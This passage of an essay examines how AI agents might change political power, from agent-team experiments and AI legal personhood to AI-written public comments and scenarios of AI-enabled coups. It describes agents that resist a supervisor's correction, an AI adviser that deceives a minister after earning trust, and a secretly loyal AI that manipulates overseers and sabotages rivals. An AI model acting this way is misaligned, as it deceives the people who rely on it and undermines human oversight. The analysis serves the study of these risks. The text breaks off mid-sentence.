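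Agents that each work for a different person can also do worse than a single agent working for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem in four simulated settings. In one, each agent served a researcher with jobs to run, and the researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%.

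Adding agents to these teams could reduce the number that acted at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, an average of 2.6 per team, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, an average of 1.6. The larger teams had different jobs and budgets, so size may not explain all of the decline, but a campaign can't assume that the work done will grow in proportion to the number of agents.

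In a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another. Clearer instructions then raised the messaging team's success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent had reached. In the shared-budget setting, adding a leader helped teams of every size. These failures look fixable, but each setting needed a different fix, and someone had to identify the problem first.

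Copies of the same model may also divide up work poorly because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each of nine agents a different number helped two models spread themselves across the available resources. One of these models went from completing an average of 6 of 8 jobs to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number did not help, so the benefit came from the numbers being different. Agents running a third model made the same choice whatever their numbers.

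Leadership and clear assignments are old remedies, and Tufekci's networked protests also suffered without them. They also affect who is in control. If agent teams work best when one agent has authority over the rest, whoever instructs that agent can direct the whole organization without winning over a staff. The experiments did not test whether a lead agent that answers to many members would do as well.

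Even that person's control might be imperfect. Kozobarich reports that when staff told the Village's agents that a document they were looking for had never existed, the agents took the correction for gaslighting. They treated their records of searching for the document as evidence that it was real. Agents may obey orders and still act on false beliefs that their supervisor can't easily correct.

### Which bottlenecks have moved

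The trials support a different answer for each input.

| Input | What agents have done | State of the bottleneck | Main limit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and written materials | Prepared a small public event in five days | Mostly removed at this scale | Capability, especially in larger teams |
| Correspondence and scheduling | Sent mass emails, reminders and confirmations | Eased | Permission to contact people, and spam filters |
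| Recruitment | Drew between 15 and about 50 people to events | Largely unchanged | Access to an audience, and people's willingness |
| Fundraising | Raised $1,984 in 2025 and $510 in 2026 | Largely unchanged | Permission, audience and donors' trust |
| Premises and purchases | Found options, but needed people to sign and pay | Unchanged | Money and legal standing |
| Hiring | Attracted many applicants, with few recorded completions | Eased for those who can pay | Money |
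| Supervision | Requested proof of work; missed cues at a live event | Slightly eased | Capability, since agents perceive the site poorly |

The permission requirement is the easiest of these limits to remove. AI Digest chose to make its agents ask before writing to strangers, and a less scrupulous operator could leave that rule out. Its agents would then send more messages but might not get more replies. In 2025, before the rule existed, the Village's agents emailed more than 50 charities about their poverty project and got nothing useful back.

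Capability limits will probably shrink as models improve, as they did between the two San Francisco events. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, found stronger evidence that agents have gained new ways of acting than that they can complete tasks reliably and recover from mistakes.

However, better models do not provide a movement with money. So far, agents have made planning easier for everyone but have not supplied other inputs that incumbents and rich challengers already have. A poor movement gains most if planning and paperwork held it back, as may well be the case for a small group of overworked volunteers.

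None of these trials faced opposition, either. Nobody wanted to stop the park cleanup, and no police force was reading the agents' messages. In 2025, a few users who posted documents about liberating AI were enough to distract the Village's agents for hours.

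## Requirements that more capable agents do not automatically meet

The AI Village's agents planned their second San Francisco event competently, but a person still had to sign the rental agreement. A more capable agent would have needed the same help, because the obstacle was the agent's legal status. An agent also has little control over how officials react, how willing supporters are to take risks and when decisions are made, however well it plans.

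### Legal standing

Only a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties under the law, can own a building, open a bank account, sign a contract or bring a lawsuit. Humans and companies are legal persons, although companies cannot vote or hold public office. AI systems generally are not legal persons, so whatever an agent buys belongs to the person or company it acts for.

Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside plants, weather and bodies of water. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law, recorded in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, that excludes software and machines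 from the definition of "person" throughout the state code. An Ohio bill would specifically bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). These laws mostly confirm existing law, since software can't own property in the other states either.

An agent can get around many of these rules if a person will act for it. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts to run AI systems for public office in Wyoming and abroad. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make his decisions in office. He lost, but if he had won, every decision would legally have been his, and he could have stopped listening to the chatbot at any time.

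An AI system that relies on a human proxy has no legal protection if the proxy cheats it. Suppose a system acting for itself earned $1 million and put it in an account under someone else's name. If that person took the money, the system could not sue. It would have to rely on the person's honesty, or on leverage over them such as future payments or blackmail. Cryptocurrency avoids part of the problem, because whoever has the key to a wallet can spend what is in it, but most landlords and printers want an ordinary contract.

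A company might be a more dependable proxy. A 2019 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog argues that in many American states, one person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that gives legal effect to a program's decisions, and then leave without dissolving the company. Software would then run a company with no members. Utah's ban would not obviously prevent this, because the legal person would be the company, not the software.

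Such a company would still need banks and suppliers to deal with it. Banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer, and this company would have none. The technology blog Rentier Digital describes a company set up for an agent called Manfred, which got a bank account in 2026. A person named Conder signed as its guarantor and would be responsible if it broke a contract.

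In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run and which would not need shareholders. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that a Senate committee was still debating the bill in late June. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous kind of company in the bill would need a human representative to sign documents, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. Jenkins (2026) reports that supporters of a similar "artificial intelligence company" in Delaware will probably get a bill introduced in 2027.

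Supporters of AI-run companies argue that they would make agents easier to hold responsible. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that a legal identity would give courts a defined target for damages. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) adds that people must identify which agent caused harm before they can decide who should pay for it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing the accountable human from a company's decisions leaves nobody to punish. Argentina's President Javier Milei replies in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President, 2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, their victims have an even greater need for identifiable assets to claim.

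Milei also suggests that AI will make it easier to start a business, leading to smaller firms and less concentrated power. But how concentrated power is depends less on the number of firms than on the number of people who control them, because one owner could run a thousand AI-managed companies without having to keep human managers loyal.

Legal standing is seldom a problem for people who use AI for their own purposes. A charity, party or corporation can already sign contracts, though some governments refuse to register groups that oppose them. The need for legal standing mainly limits AI systems acting on their own behalf, and only as long as people enforce it.

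### When letters take no effort

The right to write to an official does not guarantee that the official will care about the letter. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that politicians have long treated mail as a sign of how strongly people feel, because writing takes effort. AI removes most of that effort.

Suppose 1,000 people in a legislator's district oppose a bill strongly enough to base their vote on it, and another 30,000 oppose it mildly. When a letter takes an hour to write, 20% of the strong opponents and 0.1% of the mild ones write one. A campaign then offers a tool that composes a personal letter in one click, and 40% of the strong opponents and 10% of the mild ones use it.

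| | Letters take an hour | Letters take one click |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from strong opponents | 200 | 400 |
| Letters from mild opponents | 30 | 3,000 |
| Total | 230 | 3,400 |
| Strong opponents' share of the total | 87% | 12% |
| Total if the district had 2,000 strong opponents | 430 | 3,800 |

When letters take an hour, a district with twice as many strong opponents sends nearly twice as much mail, so the legislator can see the difference. With the one-click tool, the same district sends only 12% more. If slightly better advertising raised the share of mild opponents using the tool from 10% to 12%, it would add 600 letters, more than the 400 added by doubling the number of strong opponents.

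Nobody in this example forged a letter. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) makes the same point about public comments on regulations. Even if an agency verified every commenter's identity, the polish and number of comments would no longer indicate how much effort or knowledge went into them.

Legislators had trouble recognizing AI-written emails even in 2020, when Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails on six issues to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Reply rates for the two kinds differed by only about two percentage points overall and were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. One legislator grew suspicious of a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, but today's models rarely make such mistakes. However, replying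 takes an office little effort, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote.

AI also makes mass campaigns harder to spot. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and seven texts accounted for 38% of them. Officials could see that someone was copying and pasting, but an AI model can word every comment differently.

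### Twenty thousand comments

More than 20,000 opposing comments may have helped defeat proposed rules in California in June 2025 that would have imposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy software. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area, usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal. Its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, and insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the decision.

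Agency staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders to ask whether the messages were theirs. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages. That is worrying, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The AI's role is also unclear because CiviClick did not answer questions about it.

The campaign had a lot more than AI behind it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people from its own database, so even if every comment was genuine, only about 4% of those people sent one. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have changed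 the outcome.

Officials elsewhere have become suspicious of similar campaigns. Planning Magazine reports that a series of emails supporting a gas pipeline led county commissioners in North Carolina to suspect an organized effort. In the San Francisco Bay Area, residents said they had not sent the comments that appeared under their names.

California responded with SB 1159, a law that excludes AI systems from the "persons" who can comment on public decisions or request government records. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows that nobody voted against it in the final vote of either house, and GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that it became law on September 30, 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes the June version, which would have let agencies use software to detect AI-written text. The committee proposed protecting people's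 right to use AI for their own comments and making it illegal to pretend that a real person had taken part. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

Detection software would not solve the problem. Kreps and Kriner put its accuracy at close to 90%. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, a detector with 90% accuracy would flag 90 of them, along with 90 that people wrote themselves. The software also can't distinguish a forgery from a comment that a disabled resident wrote with AI's help. And it wouldn't help the legislator in the hypothetical district, because all 3,400 letters came from real people.

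Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators may have to rely more on opinion polls and town meetings. Pollsters choose whom to ask, so a campaign can't flood a poll with its supporters and has to change public opinion instead, which AI may be good at. But town meetings favor campaigns whose supporters will give up an evening to attend, and getting them there takes organization that persuasive AI does not provide.

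### Messages that work without showing effort

Some messages matter because of the information they contain, even if they took little effort to write. In Britain, an AI service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds on which a resident could object, then writes the objection. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. If an application breaks a planning rule, one letter pointing this out may be enough. In such cases, AI can help a challenger who has hardly any supporters by providing some of the expertise that developers already pay for.

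A flood of messages can also obstruct an agency that has to process each one. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. They did this without today's AI, and an agent could now do much the same on behalf of one person. Such disruption needs very few participants, so it is an exception to the rule that leverage requires many people.

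Any easier access to officials that challengers gain from AI may not last. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overwhelmed agencies to introduce more complicated forms or paid priority channels. A company with lawyers could cope with these much more easily than a tenants' group. Challengers might then find it harder to reach officials than they did before anyone had AI.

### Trust and risk

Officials who ignore letters may still notice people who risk arrest or losing their jobs. The best-known study of such people concerns Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to help register Black voters. Three civil rights workers were murdered as the project began. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew after the organizers had accepted them. Both groups strongly supported the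 cause. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had been more active in civil rights work, and had closer ties to other volunteers.

Committed activists tend to make activist friends, so these ties may partly have been a result of commitment. In 1993, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen re-examined the same applicants in *Specifying the Relationship between Social Ties and Activism*. Knowing another volunteer did not by itself predict participation, but it mattered when it reinforced an identity the applicant already valued, such as being a Christian or a teacher.

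An experiment in Hong Kong gives better evidence that friends matter. Bursztyn and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, paid randomly chosen university students to help estimate the crowd size at a 2017 pro-democracy march, which required attending it. These students were more likely to march again a year later, but only if the researchers had also offered the payment to enough of their classmates. The march was legal and much less dangerous than Mississippi in 1964. Still, the result suggests that an agent hiring strangers one at a time could fill a march once without creating lasting activists, and that it might do better by hiring groups of friends.

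An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, might replace some human ties. Many users are deeply attached to theirs. When Replika's maker changed its companions' behavior in February 2023, some users described grief like that of losing a loved one. Companion software could build trust with millions of people over a year, while a human recruiter can befriend only a few at a time. Its advice might then influence users far more than a stranger's arguments in a 14-minute experiment.

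In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot that encouraged him. But he was psychotic at the time and had been looking for ways to get close to the royal family before he started using the chatbot, so its encouragement may have made little difference. No published study seems to have tested whether AI companions can persuade ordinary users to take political risks.

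AI companions may be worse than friends at getting people to join risky protests. A friend who joins a banned march shares the danger, which is some evidence that the friend thinks it worthwhile. The friend will also notice who stayed home and may tell others. A companion risks nothing by urging its user to go. The user may also worry that the police could get their stored conversations from the company.

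A companion could instead introduce supporters who live near each other and let them become friends. Using AI to complement human ties might be more effective than trying to replace them. Making these introductions would give the companion's owner unusual influence over who met whom, and the owner could change the companion's instructions after users had come to trust it.

Trust matters in bargaining too. An employer who makes concessions wants to know that the strike will end, and a union leader whom members trust can credibly promise this. An agent could make the same promise, but the employer would need some reason to believe that the strikers would honor it.

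### Timing and elites

Even a movement with brave supporters has to wait for a decision it can influence. The California air district had been working on its appliance rules for nearly two years before the vote, and in that time the federal government had become hostile to such rules. In 2023, an appeals court had also struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink's campaign benefited from these conditions, which it had not created.

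Agents could help a movement notice such openings. Few volunteer groups can follow the agendas of hundreds of agencies, but an agent can do so cheaply and have a draft ready when a vote is scheduled. This may be one of the more useful things AI does for challengers, who often learn about a decision too late. But monitoring agendas does not help them if there is no opening, and an incumbent can often move the date of a vote.

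Elites usually split over things like careers, budgets and personal rivalries. A persuader can give a wavering minister good reasons to break with the government, and an agent that has read years of speeches might guess which minister is wavering. But the minister also has to consider who would protect them afterward. Reassurance from someone with votes or troops would probably matter more than a better argument.

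### If rivals get the same tools

Any advantage in persuasion may be short-lived. If one campaign wins with AI, its rivals can buy similar software before the next election. Voters can also learn to distrust AI persuasion, and officials can change the rules. People once feared that radio and television would give one side a lasting hold over voters, but in competitive democracies both sides learned to use them. On this view, AI will increase the amount of campaign messaging, but money and organization will still decide who wins.

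This is a good objection to the idea that better persuasion alone would produce lasting power, but it is weaker against the fear of a single decisive win. The campaign needed its method to work only once, for the air district's vote. California enacted its law nearly 16 months later, and the law did not reverse that vote.

Whether a short lead in persuasive AI matters depends on timing. Suppose a country holds elections every 24 months and one side has a more persuasive AI for six months before its rivals catch up. If the lead begins at a random moment, it has a 25% chance (6 in 24) of covering an election. The company that developed the AI could improve those odds by keeping it secret until the last weeks of a campaign, so that nobody had time to respond.

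Winning once does not secure lasting power. Someone who gains office through a short lead has a few years to change the election rules, replace judges or take control of broadcasters. Each step requires cooperative officials, unless machines can do their work. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when its holder already has a disciplined party and the courts and legislature are weak.

Rivals may also adapt at different speeds. A national party can copy a successful method within months, while a residents' association may not hear about it for years.

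### Which requirements agents can meet

In the table, "through a proxy" means an agent needs a person or a company to act for it. The last column covers challengers, incumbents, and AI systems acting for themselves.

| Requirement | What agents do about it | Evidence | Who already has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Work through a proxy | Several US states deny AI personhood; Argentina's bill still requires humans | Incumbents and most challengers; not AI systems |
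| Money and premises | Leave mostly unchanged | The AI Village's agents raised small sums, and a person signed for the hall | Incumbents; a few rich challengers |
| Planning, paperwork and technical expertise | Supply much of it | Agents planned a small event in five days; Objector drafts planning objections | Incumbents; AI systems, to a growing extent |
| Physical work | Work through a proxy, for pay | Agents' job listings attracted many applicants but few recorded completions | Incumbents; challengers with volunteers |
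| Convincing signs of public concern | Ease at first, until officials discount them | Comments to the California air district, followed by SB 1159 | Challengers with committed supporters; incumbents with large contact lists |
| Trust strong enough for risky action | Leave unchanged so far; companions are untested | Freedom Summer and the Hong Kong experiment | Long-established groups, whether challengers or incumbents |
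| Something opponents need, such as labor or votes | Leave mostly unchanged, apart from the power to clog an agency | The Montgomery boycott; records requests in Maricopa County | Incumbents; some challengers |
| Political opportunity | Ease noticing it, but rarely create it | The court ruling and federal pressure before the air district's vote | Nobody fully; incumbents have the most control over timing |
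| Force, or protection from it | Leave unchanged while people carry out the orders | Armies decided the outcome in Beijing in 1989 and Benin in 2025 | Governments |

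## Scenarios of AI-enabled power concentration, compared by what they require

Governments command most of the world's armed force, but only while soldiers are willing to carry out their orders. Some researchers have described futures in which AI frees a ruler from needing the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. Others imagine an AI system so persuasive that it can control what the people who command soldiers do. These scenarios involve AI more capable than today's, so no experiment can test them as a whole, but evidence about movements, coups and persuasion bears on many of the steps they depend on.

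### Persuading a few powerful people

An AI system without money, soldiers or legal standing might persuade someone who already has them. This is probably the best reply to the argument that persuasion achieves little without organization, resources and political opportunity. Hitler became chancellor after a few advisers persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him, and the Montgomery boycott reached whole congregations through a meeting of community leaders.

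How much persuasion helps depends on how many powerful people have to agree. Suppose an AI system has an independent 50% chance of persuading each member of a five-person committee. It has a 97% chance of succeeding if any one member can act alone, but only a 3% chance if all five must agree. Rules that require several signatures therefore protect against persuasion as well as corruption. They protect much less if all five members consult the same AI system, because the same misleading evidence could fool them all.

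An AI system could become the adviser an official relies on, so it may not need to win anyone over in a single conversation. For example, a finance minister's AI assistant might produce excellent forecasts for two years, then report that an auditor's warning about the assistant's developer rests on a mistake. The minister's staff agree, but they have read summaries that the same assistant wrote. The assistant's record is no evidence of honesty on this question, because a dishonest system waiting for an important occasion would have given equally good advice until then. Even so, believing the assistant would seem reasonable to the minister.

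The minister in this example defers to the assistant because it is competent, and its skill at arguing hardly matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, examines whether such deference distorts people's perception of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, but does not treat deference as a problem in itself. The minister's trust is harmless as long as the assistant is honest, but it makes dishonesty hard to notice.

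A likeable AI system might also recruit a few capable helpers, such as an engineer, a lawyer and a legislator's aide, who don't know one another but all trust the system, and divide the work among them. The AI Village's agents attracted people like Alice and Larissa Schiavo, who did things the agents could not. But those volunteers were helping to clean a park or host a reading, and the people following the project knew what it was for. Keeping a secret political effort together would require much more from its helpers.

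Organizations could also use persuasive AI on their own members, to keep them loyal and prevent splits. Avoiding splits was one of the few features consistently associated with success among the 53 challenging groups Gamson studied, so keeping members united might add more to an organization's power than converting outsiders. Large organizations could have an advantage because they have more messages from members to learn from. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can hold a real organization together.

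Skeptics point out that powerful people already have biased advisers. Military advisers may exaggerate threats, and party advisers may exaggerate the benefits of their party's policies. Leaders cope, imperfectly, by asking someone else. An official who gets advice from one company's AI system could similarly ask a rival company's system to check it. This works only if the two systems are independent and the official takes the time to compare their advice. A government that checks everything may also act more slowly than one that trusts its AI, so competition could push officials to check less.

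There may also be limits to what anyone can persuade a person to do. A minister might believe a false claim about an auditor and still refuse to hand over control of the army, because the stakes are obvious and many colleagues would object. The experiments on AI persuasion have not revealed a technique that people cannot resist, and the AI's lead over elite debaters depended on writing more and faster. But 14-minute conversations are little evidence of how persuasive an adviser could be after someone has consulted it every day for years.

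Another objection is that apparent political genius may be mostly luck. Suppose 1,024 ambitious politicians each face ten contests that are as unpredictable as coin tosses. On average, one of them will win all ten, and biographers will attribute the wins to that person's abilities. Circumstances matter too. The Depression probably did more for Hitler than his speeches did. If circumstances matter this much, even superhuman political skill might yield less power than the lives of famous leaders suggest.

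An AI system could cope with bad luck better than a single politician can, because it could advise many politicians at once. If each of 100 politicians had an independent 1% chance of winning supreme power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The system could also shift its help toward those who were doing well. But it would have to keep all 100 from telling each other about its advice, and the winner might stop listening to it.

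### The head of an AI company

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, October 2025), the would-be ruler already has most of what an AI system lacks. He runs OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems do most of its research by July 2027. Fearing that the government will push him aside, he uses an AI assistant that never refuses a request and whose conversations nobody records. He orders it to train a secret loyalty to him into the company's other systems. To give it access, he gets a few submissive employees to grant him permissions on the pretext of investigating spies.

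Later, the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain, but the secretly loyal AI advises the committee's members and talks them out of seizing more power for themselves. It also lobbies to merge rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. By late 2028 it controls or writes the software behind most social media sites, where it promotes flattering stories about the CEO. It also advises his rivals and sabotages them at crucial moments. An ally of the CEO wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. The CEO then replaces the president's other advisers with his own loyalists, until the president has little real authority.

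Kastner's main assumptions are that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its head wants to take over. The first two are in tension, as Kastner acknowledges, because a CEO who cannot inspect an AI system's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him rather than using him. Assuming that no AI system took over instead, members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a CEO would use AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. These are informed guesses, since there are no comparable cases to count.

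The CEO is in an essentially winning position by August 2027, before he has persuaded the public of anything. Kastner told readers that the CEO's initial power and prestige matter, and that he "is not some random guy". The CEO also has his audience because the company's AI runs other people's platforms. The scenario therefore shows persuasion adding to other advantages, and gives little evidence of what persuasion could do for someone who lacked them.

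Several readers of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation could do so much. One guessed, with low confidence, that it could multiply the CEO's odds of becoming dictator by at most about ten. What this means depends on where he starts:

| Chance without manipulation | Chance after multiplying the odds by ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |

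The same reader doubted that TikTok, although it influences what a great many people see, could ever have put a more pro-China candidate into office, because other powerful people work hard for their own candidates and would probably notice a large, unexplained shift. But the reader accepted that an AI system wildly better than humans at politics, as the scenario assumes, would probably succeed. Kastner thinks that even a system only as good as the best human politicians might be enough, if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

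Another reader distinguished nudging large groups, which has been studied a lot, from getting a particular person to do a particular thing, which has been studied very little. In a footnote, Kastner suggests how the CEO could become president through a few such acts. The vice president resigns over a scandal that the AI has found or invented, the president follows the AI's advice and nominates the CEO as a replacement, and then the president is forced out. Gerald Ford became president in a similar way in 1974, but both houses of Congress had to confirm him as vice president first, so persuading the president alone would not be enough.

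### Replacing the people a ruler needs

The CEO in Kastner's story gains control by influencing institutions that people still run. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concentrates on a more direct route, in which a leader replaces those people with AI. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it. AI systems that could do all of their work and obeyed one person would remove this check.

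Replacement also makes a conspiracy easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If a gifted persuader halved each person's chance of talking, the plot would stay secret about 8% of the time. If the leader instead replaced 450 of the 500 people with obedient software, it would stay secret about 60% of the time. To match that by persuasion alone, the leader would have to make each of the 500 people ten times less likely to talk, and keep them that way.

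Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make such a coup more likely. AI systems in government or the military might be openly loyal to one leader. They might be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The first two require institutions to have deployed AI widely. All three require AI that surpasses top human experts, and replacing soldiers would also require capable robots.

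Open loyalty may be the simplest of these. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson imagines the United States rushing to deploy military AI during a confrontation with China. The president insists that the systems obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers normally do. Critics object that this would let him stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to prevail. Once the robots are in service, he can send them to clear protesters, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Davidson thinks this route could work by itself, without a brilliant AI strategist, but finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough.

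Davidson suggests that the loyalty of 10% of the military might suffice if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This resembles the coups that Singh studied, in which a small force wins because the rest of the army stands aside. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how designers had trained the AI systems in the other 90%. Systems trained to defend the constitution would greatly outnumber the loyal 10%, while systems trained to wait for clear orders might not oppose it at all.

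Mass persuasion matters less in this scenario because the leader no longer has to recruit people. Today, someone who wants to remove the checks on their power needs a cause that supporters can believe in, and the cause limits what they can do. A leader with an obedient automated workforce could ignore that cause, and could later replace even the allies who helped in the takeover. But the leader would first have to persuade legislators, judges and officers to accept these systems, while those people could still refuse. Davidson also expects a successful president to avoid using more force than necessary, since it is easier to govern people who think the government is legitimate.

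Strikes would instead lose force because the government would depend less on human workers. Suppose people produce 60% of the output a government relies on, and meeting strikers' demands would cost it 20% of that output. A general strike would then cost the government more than giving in. If AI systems took over most of the work and people produced only 10%, the government could wait out a strike even if every worker joined.

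Communication could still decide a coup that uses human soldiers. In one of Forethought's illustrations, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell those officers that the coup already has broad support. This would serve the same purpose as a victory announcement on the radio, and officers might trust it more. But each officer would receive the advice privately, so it would not create common knowledge unless the officers realized they were all hearing the same thing.

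Two of Forethought's other routes depend on a large lead. Someone with much better hacking tools could take over existing military robots, or a company could build its own robots in secret. Secrecy would be difficult, because factories and materials are easier to spot than software. A lead also may not last. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* discusses restricted access to powerful AI using the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations in April 2026. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how a leader might make a short lead last, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulations while it still has influence.

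Competition between countries makes it more plausible that AI will replace soldiers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to conclude that faster and cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. It observes that human control, including people's ability to disobey, has helped prevent nuclear war, and therefore suggests that each country should want its adversaries to keep people in charge of their weapons. Rival governments would then share a reason for restraint, although it would be hard to check whether a drone has a human operator.

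### Concentration without a coup

Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes three processes that could reinforce one another: people using AI to seize control of institutions, AI making a few companies or countries enormously rich, and most other people losing the ability to understand what is happening and respond together. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could do such work, a small group with enough money could undertake equally large projects without convincing that many people to take part.

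Capable AI would tie power more closely to wealth. A billionaire who wants more workers today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job. With capable AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI. The profits could pay for still more copies.

Even a company that grew very fast would need years to outproduce the rest of the world. Suppose a company produces 1% of the world's output, more than any company does now, and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce half of the world's output after about 12 years, and 99% after about 24. Governments would have several election cycles in which to tax it or break it up. The danger is greater if the company grows much faster, or if it gains control over those decisions early.

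Elections might continue but decide less. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how this could happen in the United States. In this scenario, party insiders use AI systems from large technology companies to choose candidates, and the systems favor candidates those companies like. Few people have jobs, so voters choose whoever promises the most generous payments. Voters become richer and see little reason to object, while a small group decides on foreign policy and investment.

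Persuasion matters more here than in a military takeover, because voters could still vote the group out. The group has to keep most of them content and keep serious rivals from gaining attention. Hadshar thinks the general public may matter less than smaller groups that act as checks, such as journalists and supreme court judges. If these people come to depend on AI to sort through more information than they can read, whoever controls the AI could influence them without making a political argument.

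Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a related process, gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, so governments need their citizens less and have less reason to serve them. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares this with states that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little say over who governs. Hadshar's contented voters resemble Saudi citizens more than Venezuelans.

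Critics find these gradual scenarios vague about how society would get from one stage to the next. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that they add social and institutional change to the usual technological story without explaining it in enough detail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts it also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Saudi Arabia and Oman were not democracies to begin with, but Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy one for decades before it became authoritarian. Voters in an established democracy would probably gradually lose influence across several elections, and at first they would still have enough to respond.

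Hadshar offers several reasons why they might not. Change could come too fast for elections to keep up, and people might not notice it until they had little left to bargain with. Previous authoritarian regimes also faced foreign rivals that conquered or outcompeted them, but a single dominant power would have no such rivals. But AI companies might instead stay close together in ability, consumers might keep getting better models, and AI could make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate. In that case, Hadshar told Qureshi, the majority might become more powerful than it has ever been.

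### When elites can shape what the public wants

In Nadav Kunievsky's model in *Polarization by Design*, a governing elite that can change public opinion at low cost usually doesn't try to get everyone to agree with it. In each period there are two possible policies, and the elite learns which one it wants. It can pay to change the share of the public that supports a policy. The policy with majority support takes effect, and if support is exactly 50%, the elite chooses.

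The model assumes that large changes in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. For example, let getting its preferred policy be worth 1 to the elite, and let the cost be

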